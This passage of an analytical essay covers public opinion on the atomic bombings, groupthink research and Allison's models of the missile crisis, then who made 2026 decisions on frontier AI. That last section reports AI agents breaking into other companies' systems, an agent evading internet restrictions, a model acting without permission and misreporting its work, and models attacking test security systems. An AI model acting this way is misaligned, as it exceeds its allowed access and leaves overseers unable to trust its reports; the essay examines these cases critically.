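More people thought that the government had used too few bombs than too many. Only 14 per cent chose a demonstration, which 83 per cent of the Chicago voters had supported in one form or another. The two results are not quite comparable, because the scientists voted before the bombing and the public answered after a victory. The survey does not support Franck and colleagues, who had doubted that Americans would back the bomb's sudden use if they understood its effects, and had pointed to polls that showed opposition to poison gas. But the public had not understood the effects, so the survey is a poor test of their claim in either direction.

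Many respondents also relied on a guess about how long the war would have lasted without the bomb. More than half thought Japan would have held out for at least another six months. Feelings about the Japanese probably mattered too, since 56 per cent regarded most of them as naturally cruel and brutal.

Poll answers to Bohr's question of what to share with other countries depended heavily on the wording, so supporters of either national or international control could have claimed public backing. In October 1945, 71 per cent wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb and 17 per cent wanted the United Nations Security Council to control it, even though 65 per cent expected other countries to develop bombs anyway. A month later, a different polling organisation asked whether the country should rely for its defence on making better bombs or on a world organisation that would prevent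 anyone from using them. This time 48 per cent chose the world organisation and 43 per cent chose better bombs. Jackson reports both results.

In 1962 the public was closer to Kennedy than to Russell. In the weeks before the crisis, Gallup found that about a quarter of Americans favoured sending troops to overthrow Castro and more than 60 per cent opposed it. On 23 October, the day after Kennedy's speech, 84 per cent of those who had heard about the blockade approved of it and 4 per cent disapproved, although about one in five expected it to lead to a world war.

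The first poll is better evidence of what people wanted. By the second, the President had asked the country to support him in an emergency, and many people would probably have supported an air strike too if he had announced one. Neither poll included a question about giving up the missiles in Turkey. The public could not have an opinion on that part of the settlement because the government kept it secret.

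### Later surveys

American approval of the atomic bombings fell to between 53 and 59 per cent in Gallup polls from 1990 to 2005. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) reports that 35 per cent of 5,044 adults called the bombings justified, 31 per cent called them unjustified, and a third were not sure. Ten years earlier, Pew found that 56 per cent called them justified and 34 per cent did not, but that question had no "not sure" option. Some of the apparent fall must come from the change in the question. Many people in the earlier polls may also have had no firm view and given one because the interviewer wanted an answer.

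Opinion on the bombings also varies by sex and country. In 2025, 51 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women called them justified. In a 1991 survey cited in an older Pew Research Center article, 63 per cent of Americans and 29 per cent of Japanese said the same.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tried to recreate the choice of 1945 in an imaginary new war, rather than asking people to look back at the old one. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the advance stalls. The President can march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad. Each group read about one of three attacks on the city: a nuclear bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear bomb that would kill 2 million, or a conventional raid that would kill 100,000.

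About 60 per cent said they would approve of a president's decision to launch the nuclear attack with 100,000 deaths. With 2 million, the figure was still almost 60 per cent, Scott Sagan told an audience, as reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017). Support was lower when respondents had to choose between the nuclear attack and the ground war themselves. About 56 per cent preferred the nuclear attack at 100,000 deaths and about 48 per cent at 2 million. Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes the authors' conclusion that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear weapons in wartime.

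The experiment is strong evidence that the public would not automatically refuse, but weaker evidence of what people would want in a real war. The main versions offered only a ground war or a massacre, and only a further version included a negotiated settlement like the one Truman accepted from Japan. Some respondents gave reasons that had little to do with the scenario. War on the Rocks quotes one who wrote "Kill the cockroaches" and another who mentioned people celebrating the attack on the twin towers.

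Gallup asked Americans about an actual case in August 1950, when American-led forces were close to defeat in Korea. They opposed using the atomic bomb there by 60 per cent to 28. Gallup did not tell them that the bomb would save a particular number of soldiers, which may account for much of the difference from Sagan and Valentino's results. Their respondents were given such a number, but they answered alone, in minutes, and could not question the estimate or hear anyone argue against it.

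## What research on small groups can and cannot tell us

The men around Stimson and Kennedy could hear one another's objections, unlike people answering a survey, and this should have helped them notice more than any one of them would have alone. Psychologists have spent more than fifty years studying when discussion has this effect. Much of their work began as an argument about a theory based partly on the missile crisis.

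### Janis's theory of groupthink

In *Groupthink*, the social psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain why able men had approved the Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961, in which the CIA put a brigade of Cuban exiles ashore and Castro's forces defeated it within three days. Janis argued that people who share a heavy responsibility reassure each other. Agreement keeps up their confidence, so they go easy on their colleagues' ideas and eventually on their own. In his account, they mainly come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, rather than hiding their doubts for fear of punishment. He ruled out stupidity as the cause, and he did not think individual moods or prejudices were enough to explain the decision.

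In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) traces how Janis's list of the causes of groupthink grew. Janis began with four: a close-knit group, isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favourite option, and no methodical procedure. By 1982 he had added members who think alike, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem. He recognised groupthink by eight symptoms.

| Symptom | An example that Janis gives |
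|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers thought they could hide the American role in the landing, even after news of it leaked |
| Explaining away warnings | Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks, and if not, another four |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator Fulbright spoke against the landing, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
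| Stereotypes of the enemy | The advisers assumed that Castro had a feeble air force and a weak army, and could not put down a revolt |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA's men rebut each doubt at once |
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected in a memorandum but hardly spoke in the meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara held quite different assumptions about the plan without realising it |
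| "Mindguards", who keep bad news from the group | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger not to push his objections; Rusk did not pass on those of three other officials |

Schlesinger fits the theory less well than the table suggests. He did not come to believe in the plan, and later reproached himself for keeping quiet. Esser reports that the psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and found similar outward compliance in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, and real changes of belief in the others. A leader can draw out hidden doubts by asking for objections, but this will not help if the group's members have already been persuaded.

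Janis proposed nine remedies. The leader should ask every member to act as a critic, accept criticism himself, and not state a preference at the start. Members should consult trusted colleagues in their own departments, and outside experts should come in to challenge them. Someone should play devil's advocate at each meeting. The group should spend a whole session, if necessary, on what its rival might be thinking, and sometimes split into subgroups. Separate bodies under different leaders should work on the same question. The members should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air their remaining doubts before they commit. Janis admitted that these steps would take time a crisis might not allow, and that involving more people would lead to more leaks.

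A group that meets a second time does not necessarily reconsider its conclusions. The Interim Committee met again on 21 June 1945, after it had given its advice, and confirmed its position on using the bomb.

### The same advisers eighteen months later

Janis compared the failures he studied with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the missile crisis. The missile crisis was his strongest evidence because he considered the membership of Kennedy's group "essentially the same" as in 1961. If the same people failed and then succeeded, their talent cannot explain the difference, but Kennedy's changes to their procedures might.

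The two groups differed somewhat in membership. Janis names seven of the men involved in the Bay of Pigs decision, and five of them were on the ExComm. Schlesinger and Allen Dulles, the CIA director in 1961, were not. Llewellyn Thompson, the adviser who best understood Moscow in October 1962, was not among the seven. The tasks also differed. In 1961 the CIA brought Kennedy a plan that it had begun under Eisenhower and wanted to carry out. In 1962 the group had no finished plan to defend, and everyone remembered that the Bay of Pigs invasion had failed.

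The tapes make it harder to credit the new procedures. In Welch and Blight's summary, Janis counted Kennedy's absence from some meetings as an improvement, but Kennedy was away because of his election campaign. They think the group avoided groupthink on 27 October, but they also mention signs of it. Interviews suggest that Dillon, Nitze and Taylor either withheld some of their views from the President or later misremembered them. Vice President Johnson said little while Kennedy was in the room and became active when Kennedy left. Welch and Blight found only one passage in which anyone speculated about how fighting over Cuba might grow into a major war, and Janis counted a lack of planning for foreseeable setbacks among the effects of groupthink.

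McCauley suggested dividing the crisis into two decisions. On the first day the group quickly concluded that the missiles required a tough military response, and he classed this as groupthink. The advisers then argued at length about which response to choose, and he agreed with Janis that they did this well. The tapes of 16 October support the division. McNamara said that the missiles did not change the strategic balance, but nobody argued for leaving them in place. Quick agreement is not always groupthink, however. Kennedy had publicly committed himself in September, and his advisers may have judged correctly that he could not back down.

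The historian Lubna Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, goes further, arguing that the ExComm relied on faulty premises throughout. She says the advisers wrongly believed that the missiles were part of a plot against West Berlin, when the Soviet Union was responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. She also argues that the White House punished Stevenson for dissenting by smearing him as an appeaser. Soviet records don't settle whether the missiles were tied to Berlin. The attack on Stevenson came mostly after the crisis, so it can't explain why others kept quiet during it, unless they expected it. Her strongest point is that a group can debate its options thoroughly without examining the belief behind all of them.

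Even the success now looks less clear than it did to Janis. According to Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, historians have moved from describing brilliant crisis management to describing a "dangerous draw" that also owed something to last-minute compromise and good luck. If luck helped produce the outcome, the outcome is weaker evidence of how well the advisers deliberated.

The Presidium is another case that fits Janis's theory poorly. It backed Khrushchev's retreat in October 1962 with as little debate as it had given his plan in May. Someone who knew only how these meetings went would have predicted two bad decisions, but the retreat may have prevented a war.

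### Coding nineteen crises

Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, so he could look for faults in the failures and good practice in the successes. The main attempt to do better was Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*. They took 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War and scored the decision-making in each for seven defects:

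- an incomplete survey of aims
- an incomplete survey of alternatives
- failure to examine the risks of the preferred choice
- failure to reconsider options rejected earlier
- a poor search for information
- bias in handling the information they had
- a lack of contingency plans

Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. The more defects a case had, the worse its ratings tended to be, with correlations of a little over 0.6 for both outcomes. That is strong by the standards of social science, but with only 19 cases, it is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.2 and 0.8. A correlation of 0.6 also leaves more than half the variation in outcomes unexplained.

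In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, David Welch (1989) used the missile crisis, the best-documented of the study's 19 cases, to criticise the study. He argued that new evidence showed its sources on the crisis were incomplete, and he also criticised its conclusions and criteria. Two years earlier, however, he and Blight had agreed with Janis about 27 October. Herek, Janis and Huth replied in the same issue of the journal, accusing Welch of "major errors" in their title.

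One case out of 19 would probably not overturn the result. But if the best-documented crisis rested on incomplete sources, the others probably did too. Random coding errors would usually make a real correlation look weaker, but errors related to the outcome could create a false one. Errors of the second kind seem likely, because participants in a success tend to remember careful deliberation. Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, for example, describes long debates about morality. A coder who relied on such memoirs for the successes and on critical histories for the failures would find a link between good procedure and good results even if there were none.

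It is also possible that hard crises cause both hurried procedures and bad outcomes. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow 2002) offers some evidence against this. Schafer and Crichlow coded 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign-policy experts rate the results. The outcomes were related to the structure of the group and the way it handled information, but very little to the situation the leaders faced. Finding the pattern in a second set of cases is reassuring, but the coders again worked from published case studies, usually written by people who knew how things had turned out.

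*Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) re-examined the 19 crises to identify what lay behind the errors. Five conditions stood out: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure towards uniformity. The last three are close to Janis's own symptoms, so their link to poor thinking isn't surprising. The first two are more useful, since a government or a company can establish traditions of impartial leadership and methodical procedure before a crisis begins.

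McCauley's scores suggest that simply counting causes does not work. The Bay of Pigs and the choice of the blockade each had five of the eight causes on his list. The Marshall Plan, a success, had four, and the failure to defend Pearl Harbor had three. He concluded that the best predictors were isolation, a leader who promotes an option, and similarity among the members.

### Groupthink in the laboratory

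Unlike historians, experimenters can vary one cause at a time. The eleven laboratory studies that Esser reviewed give little support to the cause Janis thought most important, the closeness of the group. Close-knit groups did not reliably make worse decisions. In several experiments, their members reported less self-censorship than members of other groups. Esser counts this against the theory, but Janis had written that people who feel accepted are less afraid to speak. He also expected close groups to lose the wish to object. Because his theory allows for both effects, it is hard to refute by measuring how much people say.

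The evidence on leaders is better. In an experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leaders were trained to be directive proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Carrie Leana found that when leaders announced a solution early, their groups tended to accept it, although members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. A study by Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari had mixed results. Leaders who promoted their own view discouraged dissent, but their groups considered more alternatives.

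Accountability also seems to help. Marceline Kroon and her colleagues told some groups that they would have to answer for their decisions. These groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. In a follow-up, the effects appeared mainly in groups of men. In 1962 most of the ExComm did not know about the tape recorder, so they expected to answer to Kennedy and perhaps to be judged by historians, but they did not expect a record of their exact words.

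The participants in such experiments are mostly students who have known each other for an hour, or at most a term. Their leader cannot end their careers. The task usually has an answer that the experimenter knows, and a wrong choice harms no one. These differences bias the results in different directions. Real advisers have more reason to please a president than students have to please an appointed leader, but they also have more experience of arguing with powerful people and far more reason to get the answer right. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a mechanism exists than of how strong it was in the Cabinet Room.

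### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also fail without any wish for harmony. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. One candidate had the best full profile. When every member read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of the candidate's strengths, although the four could have pieced together the full profile by talking. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose the best candidate. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile.

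Chance explains part of the failure. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up in 76 per cent of discussions (1 − 0.7⁴), but a fact that only one knows will come up in 30 per cent. In a group of twelve, the shared fact will come up about 99 per cent of the time and the private one still only 30 per cent. A larger group has more private facts to draw on, but it also has more people to repeat what everyone already knows.

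The result has held up well. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Groups mentioned far more shared facts than private ones, and those that covered more of their private facts decided better. It made no difference whether people talked face to face or through a computer.

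The spring of 1945 resembles a hidden profile in some ways, since nobody presented the Interim Committee with both what Groves knew about the targets and what Grew knew about Japan. But the students were free to share what they knew and failed to, whereas in 1945 secrecy kept some of the people with relevant knowledge out of the room, and Groves may have had his own reasons for not correcting the others. A better-run discussion would have solved only part of that problem.

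Disagreement helps groups solve "hidden profiles", problems in which the facts pointing to the best answer are split among the members. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues gave 135 groups of three such a problem, a hiring decision with four candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began divided did better, even when nobody preferred the right candidate at first, because they talked longer and brought out more facts. They did best when someone already favoured the right candidate.

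Janis recommended assigning someone to play devil's advocate, but experiments published in 2001 give a reason to doubt this remedy. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people who really disagreed with people assigned to play devil's advocate, and found that real dissenters led the others to produce more original ideas. When people know that someone is playing a part, they can easily discount him and need not wonder whether he might be right. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy was the real dissenter on the Jupiter missile trade, and nobody in the room could overrule him. Bard's dissent in 1945 was also real, but he put it in a memorandum to Stimson, so the committee could not debate it unless someone there raised it.

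### Why a shared briefing matters more than headcount

A calculation first made by the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century suggests that larger groups are more likely to be right. If 11 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

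The result reverses if each person is right only 40 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 11 people is right about 25 per cent of the time, and among 101 people about 2 per cent. Intelligent people can easily do worse than a coin toss if their evidence is misleading, as it was for Stasser and Titus's students.

The result also depends on members judging independently. Suppose all 11 members read the same briefing. The briefing is sound two times in three, and each member is then right 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise it misleads them, and each is right 40 per cent of the time. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is right about 70 per cent of the time instead of 75. Expanding the group to 101 lowers this to about 67 per cent, because the larger majority almost always follows the briefing, even when it is wrong.

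The same thing happens with numerical estimates, such as the number of Soviet troops in Cuba. Independent errors partly cancel when a group averages its estimates, but shared errors do not. If the estimates are equally accurate and any two members' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The table gives this number for several group sizes.

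| Correlation between members' errors | 6 members | 12 members | 24 members | Limit for a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 24 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, twelve advisers provide less information than two independent ones, and twelve more would add almost nothing. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would double the information from the original twelve. To do that, a leader would need to choose advisers with different sources of information or collect their estimates before they heard each other's.

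Kennedy's advisers relied on the same intelligence, which put the number of Soviet troops in Cuba at no more than about a quarter of the true figure. Another dozen advisers reading the same reports would have made the same mistake. A shared briefing can still be useful, because it may make every reader much more accurate. The formula only shows that adding readers does not protect a group from the briefing's errors.

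Nobody has measured *r* for the Interim Committee or the ExComm, so the numbers illustrate the problem rather than estimate its size. Neither group decided by majority vote or by averaging. Kennedy could follow one adviser against ten, which would help if he recognised the adviser who was right and do harm if he did not.

### Allison's three models

Research on small groups is about how their members interact and make decisions. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison asked how much of a government's behaviour those interactions can explain. He analysed the missile crisis using three models, each focused on a different kind of cause.

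The rational-actor model treats a government as one person with aims, who compares the options and picks the best. To explain why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, one looks for the aim they would have served, such as defending Castro, improving the nuclear balance or gaining an advantage in Berlin. But several aims fit the same act. The model also gives no reason to look at who was in the Presidium, or whether Biryuzov knew enough about palm trees to judge if they could hide the missiles.

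The governmental-politics model would explain the choice of a blockade over an air strike as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and different amounts of influence. Its best-known rule, "where you stand is where you sit", is that officials defend the organisations they lead. Taylor fits the rule on 20 October, when he supported the air strike that the Joint Chiefs wanted, but McNamara ran the Defense Department and argued against its military leaders. Welch and Blight found little sign of such loyalties in the transcript of 27 October, where Dillon did not speak for the Treasury and even Taylor did not press for force throughout. Welch and Blight think the advisers' personal histories and ideas about the Soviet Union explain more.

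A broader version of the model includes a leader's own political survival. Robert Kennedy recalled the President saying on 24 October that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. Yet in the transcript of 27 October, the President discusses at length the harm a trade could do to the alliance and never mentions the congressional elections, which were little more than a week away. Politicians may not need to say such things aloud, so his silence is weak evidence that the elections didn't matter to him. It also illustrates Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond's 1992 complaint that the model contains so many factors that almost any outcome can be made to fit.

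American saboteurs blew up a Cuban factory on 8 November 1962. The attack came at a bad time for Kennedy, who was still negotiating over the removal of Soviet bombers from Cuba. The organisational model explains such events by plans and routines that were already under way. The government had suspended its sabotage operations during the crisis, but, according to Welch and Blight, this team had entered Cuba earlier and was acting on its own.

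In this model, organisations also supply leaders' information and options, which is one reason a dozen advisers can end up with the same errors. Deinema and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The Two Faces of American Power*, regard the model as Allison's most convincing explanation of the mishaps, but they object that Kennedy and his civilian advisers did not merely choose among the options they were given. They had specific wishes that differed from what the armed forces proposed. The model also implies that the Army, Navy and Air Force should have seen the crisis differently, and Deinema and Leydesdorff find no sign that they did. They prefer to explain the dangerous incidents by a gap between how politicians and soldiers communicate, which widens when war is near.

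One incident fits neither explanation neatly. When American nuclear forces went to their second-highest level of alert, General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command sent the order uncoded, so that the Soviets could read it. Standard procedure was to send it in code, so Power was breaking a routine. Raymond Garthoff thought Power wanted to rub in the Soviet Union's nuclear inferiority. McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, didn't find out until a conference in Florida in 1987, so the ExComm could not have corrected the signal in 1962, however well it deliberated.

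## Who has taken the main decisions about frontier AI so far

Companies rather than governments have made most of the major decisions about frontier AI. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Two such developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), made three important decisions in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In August and September, OpenAI paused some training, classified its new model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and released it with limits. Later in September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

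The fourth decision involved the American government. On 29 September six companies signed an accord on AI safety with President Donald Trump, who announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials five days later.

### Final say under the companies' own rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might cause severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff test a model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which recommends what to do. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the group's members and chair and makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and how much remaining risk to accept. They can also decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision.

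So one person authorises, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. That person is Sam Altman, the CEO, unless he has delegated the decision, and the framework does not require any delegation to be announced. It also does not give the group's size or name its members.

Anthropic's equivalent, its Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. The version history on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026) does not identify who makes the final decision, but the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force before February 2026 gave that role to the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

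The February version requires approval from both the board and the trust in one situation, when Anthropic goes ahead partly based on a marginal risk assessment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Such an assessment estimates how much danger a company adds to what its competitors are already creating. A company in a race could easily excuse almost anything this way, so it is sensible to require more than the CEO's approval.

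| Decision | Who advised | Who authorised | Who could refuse | Public record | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause promise | Not known | The board, if Anthropic followed its earlier rules | The board | New policy text and published reasons | 24 February, the day it took effect |
| OpenAI pauses training, classifies and releases Astra | Safety Advisory Group, under the framework | The CEO or a designee, under the framework | The board, by reversing the decision | Company posts with test results; a press briefing | From one day to several weeks later |
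| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety staff | The CEO or a designee, under the framework | The board, by reversing the decision | Statements to the press | 28 September, from a newspaper |
| White House accord | Not known | Trump and six executives | Any signatory | The text of the accord | 29 September, the day of the signing |

The answers about the board, the CEO and the Safety Advisory Group come from the companies' rules, which set out who was supposed to do what. The people involved may have acted differently.

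### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's decision in February changed the rules for all its later models. Inadequate safeguards were supposed to stop the company under its old promise, but version 3.0 of the policy instead requires it to explain itself. The new version relies on published safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports that estimate the danger from all the models the company has deployed. GovAI points out that Anthropic can use a Risk Report to warn that the industry as a whole is running an unacceptable risk, even if it decides to proceed itself.

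Anthropic published its reasoning in a separate post, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, made a related argument in November that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a serious argument against promising to stop regardless of what rivals do. But one would also expect a company that wants to keep going to make it, so it would help to know whether anyone on the board or the trust challenged it.

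The version history does not show who proposed the change, how many people discussed it or whether anyone objected. It does show that some readers found the new text unclear, and that on 2 April Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. That statement reassures outsiders less than the promise did, because nobody can accuse the company of breaking its word if it chooses not to pause.

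On 29 April Anthropic gave the trust new powers. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. These changes make it more likely that someone outside management will examine the company's reasoning, but they do not allow the trust to order a pause.

### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI's decisions on Astra have the fullest public record of the four, because the company published three posts about them in less than four weeks. In the first, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company wrote that after a few days of test results it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without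 human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a briefing on 18 August where OpenAI gave reporters more details. The company said it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

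OpenAI's next post, *Path to Astra* (2026), followed on 1 September. OpenAI now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it told the public. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model it released on 3 September was the most capable it had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

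The date of the two-week pause is less clear. In its September post, OpenAI says the pause came after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. If the pause began soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, it was over before reporters heard about it. The restrictions of 7 August had a different cause, the test results on Astra. OpenAI apparently made at least three decisions, which some press reports treat as one: to pause the training, to restrict work on Astra, and to hold back the largest run for longer.

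OpenAI was also changing its rules as it applied them. In the 2025 framework, it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. According to Axios, it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. The post of 1 September cites the existing threshold and doesn't announce a new version. The detailed safeguards in the 2025 text are for the lower level, High. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

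OpenAI stopped some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. This may well have complied with the rule, because in early August the company had not confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it listed its new controls in the first announcement. But OpenAI itself wrote the new requirements and decided that Astra met them, and it wanted to sell the model. Its staff probably understood the risks better than anyone else could have at the time, which is a reason to trust their technical findings but a weaker reason to trust the company's judgment of how much risk other people should bear.

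The September post says much more about the evidence than about the people who weighed it. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. An outsider can use these figures to ask whether refusing about nine requests in ten is enough for a model with Astra's abilities. The post does not give a pass mark, although OpenAI promised more detail in a later document. It uses "we" for nearly every decision and does not name anyone who thought the result was good enough.

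### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company confirmed this the same day, according to Ray's (2026) *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a halt to training and other work with its most capable models after an agent in training, a different model from Astra, got past its internet restrictions.

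Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the reasons for the pause to the newspaper, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* summarises them. In tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a more persistent model, which customers would presumably like, against one that stayed within its instructions.

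This is the best evidence that safety staff can influence what OpenAI releases, because they found a fault and the company gave up a planned product. Jain helped explain the decision, but under the framework her department could only advise, and the authority to decide belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. The public is also more likely to learn about advice that a company follows than about advice it rejects. If the CEO overruled safety staff who objected to an earlier release, the public might know only about the release.

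Shelving GPT-6.1 had a limited effect on OpenAI's plans. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The next day it published a document describing the GPT-6.1 decision as a postponement to give it more time to meet its safety criteria. "Shelved" may therefore be too strong a word for the outcome, even if it was accurate in September.

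### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of a lunch on 29 September. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* identifies the executives. Four lead companies that train AI models: Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The fifth, Jensen Huang, leads Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips that the others use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of Altman.

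Trump posted a copy of the agreement. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also agreed to work to ensure that their systems do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force.

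Seven people signed the accord, which makes it the only one of the four decisions for which the public knows exactly who gave final approval. Much less is known about how they reached the agreement. Neither newspaper reports whether any company asked for stronger or weaker terms, who drafted the text, or who else attended the lunch, so it is not known how many people shaped the accord.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The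 force has four or six members, depending on the report, and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

It is unclear how much authority the new task force has over frontier AI. Trump assigned it to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead and the government's dealings with companies and the public. He did not say whether it could delay a model, order a test or punish a company that broke the accord. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that it would examine existing law and what Congress might do. Trump described the task force as a consequence of the accord, but he had already announced plans for an AI task force in September. Some members have legal powers in their other jobs, so the task force may matter more than its announced duties suggest.

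### What the public record leaves out

Neither company has published anything comparable to Arneson's notes of 1945, which list who attended, or Kennedy's tapes, which record who argued for what. The number of people present for each of the three company decisions is unknown. Nor is it certain that each decision was made in one meeting, since staff may have settled much of it in messages and shared documents.

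Internal records probably exist. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to documenting the reports sent to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, although the company can restrict access to highly sensitive information. Journalists or a court might one day obtain these records. Kennedy's tapes were secret for years, so the lack of public minutes a few months after a decision is weak evidence that nobody kept any.

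Even a complete set of Safety Advisory Group papers would not fully explain a decision, because the CEO or a designee makes the final choice. In the framework, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning about major releases, but not to recording that person's reasons for accepting or rejecting the group's advice. A published justification is useful, but OpenAI writes it after making the decision, and for customers and regulators as well as for the record.

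The companies also mostly decided when to disclose information. OpenAI announced its 6 August finding the next morning, though it could have waited. But outsiders learned from a newspaper that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it.

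### Staff, outside testers and the law

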